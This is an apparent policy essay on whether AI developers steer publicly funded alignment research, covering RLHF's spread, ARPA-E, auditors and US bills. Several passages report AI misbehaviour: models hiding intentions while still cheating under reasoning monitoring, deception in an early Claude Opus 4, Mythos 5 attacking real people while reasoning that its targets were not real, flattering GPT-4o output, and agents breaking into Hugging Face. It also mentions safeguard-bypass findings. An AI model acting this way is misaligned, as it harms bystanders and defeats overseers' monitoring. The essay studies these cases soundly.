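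The developers also have links to the project's advisory board, whose members "guide the direction and research focus" of the project, according to UK AISI. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. Most of the other advisers are academics, including Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won a grant. Nothing suggests that Bengio helped choose LawZero, and AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first review onward. But AISI does not name the members of the selection board or set out the funders' separate criteria in its guidance, so the public cannot check the safeguards.

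The British government has its own reasons to keep developers happy. The month it launched the project, it also signed a broader agreement with OpenAI covering security, AI infrastructure and the use of AI in public services, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). Ministers also present alignment research as a way to get more people to use AI. At the launch, the government said that lack of trust was one of the largest barriers to adoption and that solving alignment would remove it. DARPA justifies AI Forge in much the same way, and the same objection applies here.

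### Why human feedback training spread

The best-known alignment method that developers have adopted is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed an early version in 2017, partly because it is hard to write down exactly what people want from an AI. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing a person pairs of short clips and asking which looked better. The training took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the person's time.

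Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time. They called the result InstructGPT. About forty contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. From these rankings the researchers trained a second model to give every answer a score, r, such that

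probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If A scores two points more than B, for example, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time. Finally, the researchers trained the language model to produce answers with high scores. They penalized it for moving too far from the version that imitated the contractors, because without the penalty it could learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

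The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time when it was the same size as GPT-3. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% of the computing needed to train GPT-3. A developer could therefore give its customers a much better product with little extra computing, or a slightly better one with a model less than a hundredth of the size.

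The safety results were good but less striking. InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks that required it to rely on a supplied text, and it produced about 25% less toxic language when asked to be respectful. It was not significantly less biased. It also did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests, a loss the researchers called an "alignment tax". They recovered most of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into InstructGPT's training.

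OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its business customers in January 2022. It trained ChatGPT in a similar way and released it that November. Other developers also trained their chatbots with human feedback. If this training had made models more honest but less pleasant to use, it would surely have spread more slowly.

Two features of this history limit what a public agency can learn from it. OpenAI employed many of the people who developed the method, so there was no handover between organizations. The method also took five years to get from the simulated robot to a product, and a customer looking for useful results would have had little reason to pay during that time.

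Adoption also let the developer decide what counted as an improvement. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model using a training method that had come from alignment research. OpenAI chose the signals to train on, which included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the ratings rewarded answers people enjoyed. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that users in its trials had seemed to like the model, while some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The company released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

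### Methods that cost speed or money

Debate, which features heavily in AISI's agenda, is less attractive to developers. Irving proposed it with two colleagues in 2018, when he worked at OpenAI. It requires at least two models to argue and somebody to judge them, and it would be most useful for systems that know far more than their supervisors. It offers little to a customer who wants a quick answer today. Developers have experimented with debate, but none has announced that it is a standard part of training a commercial model.

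To act on some safety research, a developer has to give up something profitable. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they act. When they penalized a model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. They suggested that developers might have to avoid training on the written reasoning, even where doing so would improve the model, so that people can still monitor it. A developer that follows this advice has nothing new to sell and may fall behind one that doesn't.

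But developers do adopt some safeguards that make their models more expensive to run. In early 2025 Anthropic tested a set of filters that check both what users ask and what its model answers. The filters cut the success rate of one large set of attempts to get around the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, but increased the computing needed to run the model by about 24%. Anthropic still introduced filters of this kind with Claude Opus 4 that May, to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It was partly following a rule it had already set, because its safety policy called for stronger protection once a model might be able to give such help. It also had a strong reason to avoid being the developer whose chatbot helped someone make a biological weapon.

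### When outsiders' findings changed practice

Developers have responded quickly when public testers found security flaws. In 2025 CAISI discovered that an attacker could combine two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on a person's behalf, to control that computer and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways around the company's safeguards against biological misuse, and the company changed its software and filters in response to some of them.

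Anthropic made a bigger change that year after testers from AISI and CAISI found a general method of getting past the filters on its models. The company redesigned part of the system instead of blocking that one method. This is probably the clearest case of a public body changing how a developer protects its models.

Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, provides an example closer to alignment. It found so much deliberate deception in an early version of Claude Opus 4 that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even within the company. Anthropic trained the model further before release and said it had largely dealt with the underlying problem. However, Anthropic's own staff had noticed similar behavior, so Apollo's advice may only have strengthened a decision the company would have made anyway. In October 2026, METR, an independent evaluation group, published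 a review of how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents, and OpenAI then extended that monitoring.

In each of these cases, an outsider found a specific fault in a particular system, and the developer could correct it without giving up much. The companies chose to publicize most of these cases, so developers may look more responsive than they are. None involved a developer adopting a new training method from a publicly funded program. Public bodies seem to have had more success getting developers to act on tests than getting them to adopt methods, although the Alignment Project's first grants are less than a year old.

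A finding that doesn't point to a particular fix is harder to act on. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to attack real people unconnected to the test by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly.

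The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when a model appears to believe it is in a simulation. Anthropic could adopt that recommendation in its own tests immediately. But nobody yet knows how to train a model to stop inventing excuses of this kind. The Alignment Project's grants fund research on problems like this, which a developer can't solve quickly.

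### Do developers pull research toward capability?

The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Developers mostly adopt research that improves their products or makes them cheaper.
2. Researchers and funders notice what developers adopt, and want their own work to be adopted too.
3. They therefore choose more projects that improve products and fewer that only make models safer.
4. Public funding does not correct the imbalance, because it relies on the same developers for money, advice and models.

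Developers' use of human feedback training is strong evidence that they like research that improves products, but they also fear failures. Anthropic accepted the extra computing time its filters require, and OpenAI withdrew a model that many users liked. Lawsuits matter as well. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and the company introduced parental controls about a month later. In 2026, Redwood Research helped investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). A company that wants to avoid another such incident has good reason to pay for research on controlling agents.

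So the premise is too strong as it stands. Fear of lawsuits would not pull research toward capability, but it would still lead developers to favor work on failures that are visible, likely to happen soon and easy to blame on one company. A model that gives slightly slanted advice to millions of people may never cause an incident, and neither may one that does careless work when its developer asks it to help with safety research. Research on these problems could therefore be left without users.

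There is less evidence that researchers choose their topics to suit developers. Many hope to work for a developer or need its computing power, and AISI asks applicants to think about industry's needs. Yet 800 teams applied to a program with a heavily theoretical agenda, and AISI said it had no preference between immediate and long-term benefits. The money seems to have mattered more to applicants than what OpenAI or Anthropic was likely to adopt. Some researchers react against the developers' priorities. The AISI staff who joined the new nonprofit did so because, according to *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the developers' experimental research is unlikely to show in advance that it would be safe to train an AI far more capable than people.

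The awards give only slight support to the idea that projects are shifting toward capability. AISI highlighted three of the sixty. In one, a Stanford team is studying an optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. The researchers want to make the outcome of training more predictable, so that people can steer a model toward safer behavior. They will also test whether a related change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. A developer could use faster training immediately and might never use the research to make its models safer.

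LawZero's project has the opposite problem. Bengio's team is designing an AI in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The team is training the checker to have as little agency as possible, so that it doesn't pursue goals of its own, which may make deception less likely. But developers now make much of their money from agents that pursue goals for users, so they have little reason to replace them with LawZero's system. The third project, by economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere, applies the theory of incentives to AI and is partly meant for policymakers, who can use it without a developer's permission.

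If AISI judged these projects in two years by what developers had adopted, the optimizer would probably look best. A fund that chose its next grants on that basis would shift toward capability research without anyone having asked it to. AISI has not said it will judge projects this way, and after only one round of grants, it's too early to tell whether it would.

Finding money that doesn't depend on developers is difficult. Stan reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and that the next wave of philanthropic money depended on AI companies selling shares to the public. Anthropic has since done so. Donors who became rich from AI shares may give more freely than a company would, and some are presumably worried about what they helped to build. They would still have a financial interest in the industry's success until they sold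 their shares. Governments can pay without that conflict, but AISI could not fund all the proposals it liked from the original £15 million.

Supporters of working with developers also argue that research protects no one if developers ignore it. This is nearly true of training methods, since even one that perfectly cured deception would achieve little if companies kept training models the old way. It is less true of tests, because a regulator or a hospital can refuse to use a model that fails one, whatever its developer thinks. Developers might also ignore a theoretical idea for years and then need it badly after a serious failure, provided that someone had funded the work to develop it.

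The evidence therefore suggests that developers have most of their influence when they decide which research to adopt, and much less when AISI decides what to fund. A public program can tolerate the first kind of influence as long as it does not judge the value of its research by whether developers adopt it.

### Dependence on the companies' models

Developers also have a source of influence that costs them almost nothing, because researchers who want to study the most capable models need the companies' permission. OpenAI acknowledges that developers are uniquely placed to do alignment research that depends on such models and on large amounts of computing. The Alignment Project offers its researchers cloud computing and credits for using commercial models over the internet. These are enough to study what a model writes, but interpretability researchers need its weights, and researchers testing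 a new training method need to retrain it.

In 2025, Apollo Research worked with OpenAI to train two models to follow written rules against deceiving people. In tests, the rate of covert rule-breaking fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. Part of the improvement may have come from the models detecting more often that they were being tested. Only OpenAI could retrain those models, so if it had refused at the start, Apollo would have had no results to publish.

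Outright refusals are probably less common than caution. METR tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 and received more information than usual about how OpenAI had trained it. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's report. METR disclosed this and noted that it had not accepted such a condition for its other published reports. There is no sign that OpenAI removed anything important. But a group that hopes to test the next model has a reason to word its criticism carefully, and readers can't tell what it chose to leave out.

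AISI has a stronger position than a university or a nonprofit. It advertises "priority access to top models" to prospective staff, and developers value a government's opinion of their safeguards. It works with several competing companies, so it could keep operating if one stopped cooperating. It published a report on Mythos 5 that was unflattering to Anthropic, even though Anthropic supplied it with models and was a partner in the Alignment Project.

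Openly released models reduce the dependence further. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in hacking tests as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Anyone with enough computing power can examine the weights of these models, retrain them and publish the results without a company's legal approval. Alignment researchers can therefore do much more on their own than when the best open models were far behind. But a method that works on GLM-5.2 may fail on a model built and trained differently, and only Anthropic can find out whether it works on Claude.

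## Ways to get research adopted without letting the adopter set the agenda

A research agency whose likely users are free to ignore its work has to give someone the job of finding adopters. The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, has done this since 2009. It copies much of DARPA's design, but the Department of Energy does not buy batteries and solar panels the way the Pentagon buys missiles, so manufacturers, electricity companies and investors decide what happens to ARPA-E's results. They are no more obliged to use those results than an AI developer is to use the Alignment Project's.

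### ARPA-E's market planning

Congress told ARPA-E to pursue advances that industry was unlikely to attempt alone because the technical and financial risks were too great. The agency's first call for proposals attracted 3,700 short papers. It invited 334 full applications and chose 37 projects. ARPA-E specialists help each project team write and carry out a technology-to-market plan.

The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), a review that Congress ordered, describes a program on new semiconductors for power equipment. After looking at the price of existing silicon devices, ARPA-E set a target of less than 10 cents per amp for the new ones. The program's four main tasks included making the materials, building working devices, and finishing a market plan. The researchers therefore served buyers by working toward a price target that no single company could change to suit itself.

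The reviewers examined ARPA-E's first six years. About half of its projects had led to peer-reviewed journal papers, 13% to patents and a quarter to further funding. The reviewers found this encouraging, but only about three years' worth of projects had finished, and the figures don't show how the same teams would have done without market planning. Academic teams found the advice useful, but companies that already knew how to develop and sell products did not. The National Academies therefore suggested making full plans optional, as long as every team described what products might follow if its technology worked. The reviewers also warned that pressing ARPA-E for short-term successes could seriously harm its work.

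Anna Goldstein and three colleagues made a better comparison in *Nature Energy* in 2020. They followed 25 start-ups that ARPA-E had funded in 2010, along with start-ups it had rejected and similar clean-energy companies. ARPA-E's start-ups filed patents at about twice the rate of similar companies. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, but they had no clear advantage over other clean-energy start-ups in raising venture capital, surviving, being acquired, or going public. The sample is small, and ARPA-E may have picked companies that were already inventive. Still, the results suggest that its money and advice helped start-ups more with inventing things than with finding buyers.

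ARPA-E has also had trouble defending itself. The White House proposed closing it in 2017, and the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation (2017) thought it significant that Congress had to save it. DARPA has generals who would object if it were closed. An agency with many possible users, none of whom depends on it, can't count on that kind of support.

An alignment program could hire similar specialists who know how developers train models, what auditors can measure and how hospitals buy software. The program might set a limit on the extra computing a safeguard may use, instead of a price per amp. The extra computing Anthropic accepted for its filters gives some idea of how much a developer will tolerate. But such a limit would also be a mild form of customer pull, because it would rule out slow methods that a hospital might accept. Theorists should probably not have to write a market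 plan.

### Several customers, none with a veto

A program with several customers can keep its purpose if one leaves. This protects the research agenda only if any customer is free to adopt a result and none can block a project.

The Health Effects Institute, an American nonprofit that studies air pollution, has worked roughly this way since 1980. The Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry each provide about half of its core funding. An independent board runs it, one committee of scientists selects the studies, and another reviews the findings. In the late 1990s, industry disputed two large studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. The institute had outside scientists reanalyze the original data, and in 2000 they largely confirmed the results. Companies found the reanalysis hard to dismiss because they had helped pay for it.

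This arrangement depends on sponsors who want different things. Five AI developers would behave like a single customer on a topic that embarrassed all of them. A regulator and a developer would balance each other better. AI Forge's council of buyers and sellers has some of this balance, though both groups have reasons to want AI adopted quickly.

Too many customers can also ruin a project if each one adds its own requirements. After DARPA's SPEAKeasy radio succeeded, the Pentagon started the Joint Tactical Radio System to build one family of software radios for all the services. It had to satisfy so many users that its main ground radio became heavy, expensive and late. The Pentagon canceled that radio in 2011, after spending roughly $6 billion on the whole program. A program manager therefore needs the power to refuse adopters' requests, even if no adopter can veto the project.

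### Separating those who choose topics from those who adopt

Congress gave ARPA-E's managers some independence from the rest of the Department of Energy. The agency's director reports directly to the energy secretary, and Congress funds the agency separately, without specifying how to divide the money. Program directors read outside reviewers' comments before recommending projects, but they don't have to follow the reviewers' scores. Companies can explain what they need but don't make the awards.

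The Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency had a similar mandate on paper. Congress created it in 2002 inside the department that would use its results. In 2007 testimony to Congress, quoted by the National Academies, William Bonvillian said that officials elsewhere in the department limited the agency's funding and in effect made its award decisions. The agency had $38 million that year, compared with DARPA's $3.1 billion. The department mostly kept it to conventional, moderate-risk projects because it was unwilling to let the agency use the department's legal authority for bolder research.

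Separating researchers from adopters can go too far. Researchers who never meet a user may build a tool that needs access no developer would grant, or a test that no auditor could afford to run. A sensible compromise is to let adopters describe their problems and what would stop them from using a result, but not score proposals. The agency could also publish each suggestion and who made it, so that outsiders could see which problems the adopters raised and which ones the agency left out.

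The agency's staff must be able to judge the adopters' advice for themselves, as the 2014 review of NIST's cryptography recommended. Staff who can do this in alignment are expensive to hire, because AI developers pay far more than the civil service does.

### A protected share for work with no adopter

An agency can also reserve part of its budget, perhaps a quarter, for research that nobody has asked for. Reviewers would judge proposals only on their importance and technical quality, so the lack of a customer would not count against them. Projects could still have milestones, and managers could still end them.

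This money is hard to protect. British departments never had to pay the surcharge that Lord Rothschild wanted for this purpose. From 1977 to 2000, the US Department of Energy ran a small division for novel, high-risk energy research, with a budget of $10 million to $11 million a year in the mid-1990s. The department merged the division into a larger program in 1995, later asked Congress for only $3 million for it, and then barred it from starting new work of this kind. ARPA-E's designers responded by putting its money in a separate fund.

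Managers might not spend protected money even when they are allowed to. From 1990 to 2006, the National Science Foundation let its program officers make small exploratory grants without the usual outside review. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) cites a finding that more than 10% of these projects led to transformative results. But program officers spent much less on them than the rules allowed, perhaps because a safe grant is easier to defend. A protected share of funding therefore needs a minimum as well as a maximum.

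Protected money can also support weak research for years, since no user tests it. Independent reviewers could compare the protected projects every few years and close the least promising. They would have to avoid counting adoptions, or users would regain their influence through the review.

### Open licenses and the right to publish

Open licenses like AI Forge's protect research when a developer adopts a tool, because the developer can't prevent a rival, a regulator or a hospital from adopting it too. The right to publish matters as much, because a customer that can delay a report can hide a result it dislikes.

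Kraprayoon proposed different terms for a research consortium led by DARPA and NSF. Companies would contribute computing and access to their models and keep full commercial rights to the results, while the government would have unlimited rights for its own purposes. The commercial rights would attract companies, and a firm that has to spend heavily to finish a product may need some protection from competitors. But a private hospital would not share the government's rights, so it might have to buy a publicly funded safety tool from the developer whose model it wanted to check. An open license makes more sense for tests and training methods, which developers can often use without building a new product around them.

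An open license also doesn't fund maintenance, a problem that remains unsolved for ARIA's tools too. In 2014 security researchers found a serious flaw in OpenSSL, free software that much of the internet used to encrypt traffic. Thousands of companies relied on it, but its developers had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. An agency that wants its tools to last would have to fund maintenance after the research ends, perhaps by charging the largest users a fee.

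### Regulators, auditors and insurers as customers

Developers and military services mostly want AI that works for them. Regulators, auditors and insurers can benefit from evidence that an AI system fails, so they are natural users of the research that developers are least likely to finish. These users would want tests and interpretability tools more than training methods.

This approach can work well, as it has in car safety. Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which in 2012 began crash tests in which only a front corner of the car hit the barrier. Only three of the first eleven models earned a good or acceptable rating, and manufacturers soon began to strengthen their designs. The institute did not need anyone's cooperation because it could buy the cars, and it could use decades of accident claims to identify which crashes mattered.

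An insurer of AI has neither advantage, since it can't buy an unreleased model and has few past claims from which to calculate a premium. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from some business policies. The insurers that stay in the market will probably want tests for frequent, moderate losses, such as an agent that deletes a client's records. They have less interest in catastrophes, since a policy has a maximum payout. Kraprayoon makes the related point that when many AI agents interact and something fails, companies have little reason to pay for prevention if nobody can tell which of them was at fault.

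Regulators need tests that will survive a challenge in court, and they would tend to favor established methods over better ones that experts still dispute. They may also concentrate on the last failure that made the news. But they can ask about harm to people who are not anyone's customers, which few other adopters will do.

Auditors are the hardest case because their incentives depend on who hires them. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to financial accounting firms, which should be a warning as well as a recommendation. Arthur Andersen, for example, earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work, and approved accounts that hid enormous debts.

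An experiment in India shows that the way auditors are hired and paid can greatly affect what they report. Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For about half of the 473 factories in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution.

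The experiment suggests that the rules for hiring auditors can determine what kind of alignment research auditors buy, although measuring smoke is much easier than measuring whether a model hides its intentions. An auditor that wants a developer to hire it again will look for tests that are quick, cheap and unlikely to cause trouble, while one that faces random checks will want tests that find faults.

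### Adoption required by law or procurement

A government can also require adoption, by law or by refusing to buy anything that doesn't comply. This gives researchers a large market immediately, but it can force people to use something that doesn't suit them. The Pentagon sponsored the programming language Ada, partly to make military software more reliable, and from 1991 a law required the services to use it wherever this was cost-effective. Contractors sought exemptions, most commercial programmers learned other languages, and the Pentagon dropped the requirement in 1997. Ada was a good language, and engineers still use it in aircraft and trains. A requirement for a certain level of reliability might have lasted longer than one for a specific tool.

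Congress is considering AI requirements of that broader type. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Control over release | Likely buyer of new tests |
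|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organizations | Government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | The verification organizations |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organizations | Developers would need approval before each release | The verification organizations and the licensing regulator |
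| SAFE AI Act, a draft from three members of the House | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block release | The government |

The last column is a judgment about incentives. The bills are about safety rather than research funding, but each would create organizations that need better tests and have a legal reason to use them.

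The original FRONTIER Act shows how a law could do this. Its sponsors proposed it on July 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed verification organization. At least every six months, the organization would send its findings to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer could not ask for changes before officials saw the report, whereas OpenAI could have asked METR to change its report on GPT-5 before the public saw it.

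To get a license, a verification organization would have to explain what tests it would use and how it would keep them current. It would lose the license if advances in AI made its methods obsolete. It could also lose it if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. These rules would give verification organizations a strong reason to follow alignment research and to pay for some of it.

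But the developer would still choose the organization. The July text requires verification organizations to be independent of the AI industry, and it forbids developers from tying payment for a separate annual audit to the result. Neither rule would stop a developer from hiring a more lenient organization the next time. Assigning auditors at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would deal with this better.

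A legislature can create customers for neglected research, but the law's definitions would also influence which research they want. The July text concerns catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It covers models that evade their developers' control, and it requires developers to report deception that significantly raises the danger. It does not cover lawful activity by the federal government, so auditors would have little reason to buy tests of how a military model might harm civilians. They also wouldn't need tests for slightly slanted advice given to millions of people.

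The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined more than a dozen other organizations in asking the Senate for mandatory, independent audits and for safety standards written by the government rather than by companies. ARI separately criticized the July bill, saying that the private audit market would take years to set up and that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model. The revised bill addresses the complaint about release decisions but not the one about how long the audit market would take to set up.

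Developers know how much these details matter. OpenAI has supported the FRONTIER Act's independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent legally. A developer that helps write the law can influence what its auditors look for without speaking to a researcher.

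The SAFE AI Act would rely less on auditors. Its sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties, which should make developers and their insurers willing to pay more for work on AI control. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a given level of human oversight. CAISI would then need a way to measure oversight, and hardly anyone now has a commercial reason to develop one.

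Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem, given the pace of AI. But a public research program could use the delay to prepare tests for evaluators who don't yet exist. This would be risky, because the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill in the next one, and the final requirements may be quite different.

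### The December 31 deadline

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to hire outside auditors much sooner. They signed an accord with the White House in September, and on December 3 they agreed to dates for carrying it out, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31 each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

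The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the controls are meant to monitor models' alignment in critical areas and stop them from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. This is a market for research on AI control. But four weeks is too short for an auditor to commission new work, so the first audits will have to rely on existing tests. The pledges are voluntary, there is no deadline for finishing the audits, and each company hires its own auditor. If the auditors find little, it will be hard to tell whether the models are safe or the tests are weak.

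The states may move faster than Congress. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports for the most capable models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Massachusetts Senate passed a requirement that independent evaluators test such models for catastrophic risks. Mendelsohn (2026) explains in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the House version of the bill omits the requirement, and that the proposal will expire if the two chambers don't agree by January 5.

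### Payment on adoption

An agency could instead pay researchers, or the adopter, only when someone puts a result to use. The best-known example is an advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to subsidize the vaccines for poor countries, and drug companies received the money only as they supplied doses. The commitment got vaccines to many millions of children, but the companies had nearly finished developing them before it began, so it provides little evidence about whether such a promise can start new research.

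Kraprayoon recommends advance market commitments for AI security problems with clear technical milestones, such as protecting the large computing clusters used to train models. That seems right, because a buyer can specify in advance what counts as success. These commitments would not suit theory, or university teams, which can't wait several years to be paid.

Payment on adoption gives the adopter more influence than any of the other designs. A researcher whose income depends on a developer's decision will study what the developer wants, and the developer may collect a subsidy for something it would have done anyway. An agency could reduce these problems by paying more for results that developers have been reluctant to use, or by paying when a regulator or auditor adopts a test. Funding much early research this way would still be unwise.

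### An invented example

The following example and its numbers are invented. An agency can afford two of four projects, which all cost the same. Project P keeps military AI agents within their orders when they lose radio contact. Project Q is a training method that helps commercial agents finish long jobs. Project R is a test for deception, and Project S is a theory of how to train very capable models safely. The second column gives each project's value to the public if anyone adopts it, on an arbitrary scale.

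| Project | Value if adopted | Chance defense adopts | Chance a developer adopts | Chance a regulator adopts | Chance at least one adopts | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 80% | 30% | 10% | 87.4% | 1.75 |
| Q | 3 | 40% | 90% | 10% | 94.6% | 2.84 |
| R | 8 | 20% | 20% | 60% | 74.4% | 5.95 |
| S | 10 | 5% | 20% | 10% | 31.6% | 3.16 |

The figures in the sixth column depend on the three customers deciding independently. For R, the chance that all three refuse is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.256, so the chance that at least one adopts it is 74.4%. Multiplying this by R's value of 8 gives an expected value of 5.95.

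GAO found that visible demand from the start helped DARPA's programs reach users, so a manager might reasonably pick the two projects most likely to be adopted. The next table compares that rule with two others.

| How the agency chooses | Possible customers | Projects chosen | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest adoption | Defense only | P and Q | 2.8 |
| Likeliest adoption | A developer only | P and Q | 3.3 |
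| Likeliest adoption | All three | P and Q | 4.6 |
| Value × chance | All three | R and S | 9.1 |
| Value alone | None recruited, so each project has a 5% chance | R and S | 0.9 |

Adding customers helps even if the agency keeps choosing the projects most likely to be adopted, although the agency still funds the same two projects. The expected value doubles when the agency also considers how much each project would matter. Most of the gain requires both changes. With a developer as the only customer, considering both a project's value and its chance of adoption would favor Q and S, but would raise the expected value only from 3.3 to 4.7.

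The agency that ignores adoption chooses the same projects as the best-performing agency but achieves a tenth of the result. The entire difference comes from finding customers, which ARPA-E pays its market specialists to do. An agency that avoids adopters altogether to protect its agenda could therefore do worse than one that follows a single customer.

The result depends heavily on the assumed numbers, though. R stays in the best pair unless its value falls from 8 to below 3.8, but if S's value were less than about 9 rather than 10, the agency should fund Q instead of S. If R and S each had at least a 16% chance of adoption without any help, rather than 5%, choosing by value alone would beat following the defense customer.

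The customers may not decide independently either. A developer might refuse a test because it expects regulators to ignore it. In the extreme case, where nobody adopts a project unless its keenest customer does, S has only a 20% chance of being adopted, and the best pair is Q and R, with an expected value of 7.5. The example also treats adoption by any customer as equally valuable and adds no value for a second adopter, but a deception test that only a military service used would protect fewer people than one that regulators applied to every developer.

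A real agency would have to estimate the values before the research began, and a manager could give a favorite project a high value to get it funded. To help prevent this, outside reviewers could estimate the values while the market specialists estimate the chances of adoption, with neither group seeing the other's figures until both had finished. The agency could then publish both sets of estimates and compare them with what had happened ten years later. The National Academies thought ARPA-E should follow its own projects for at least about that long.
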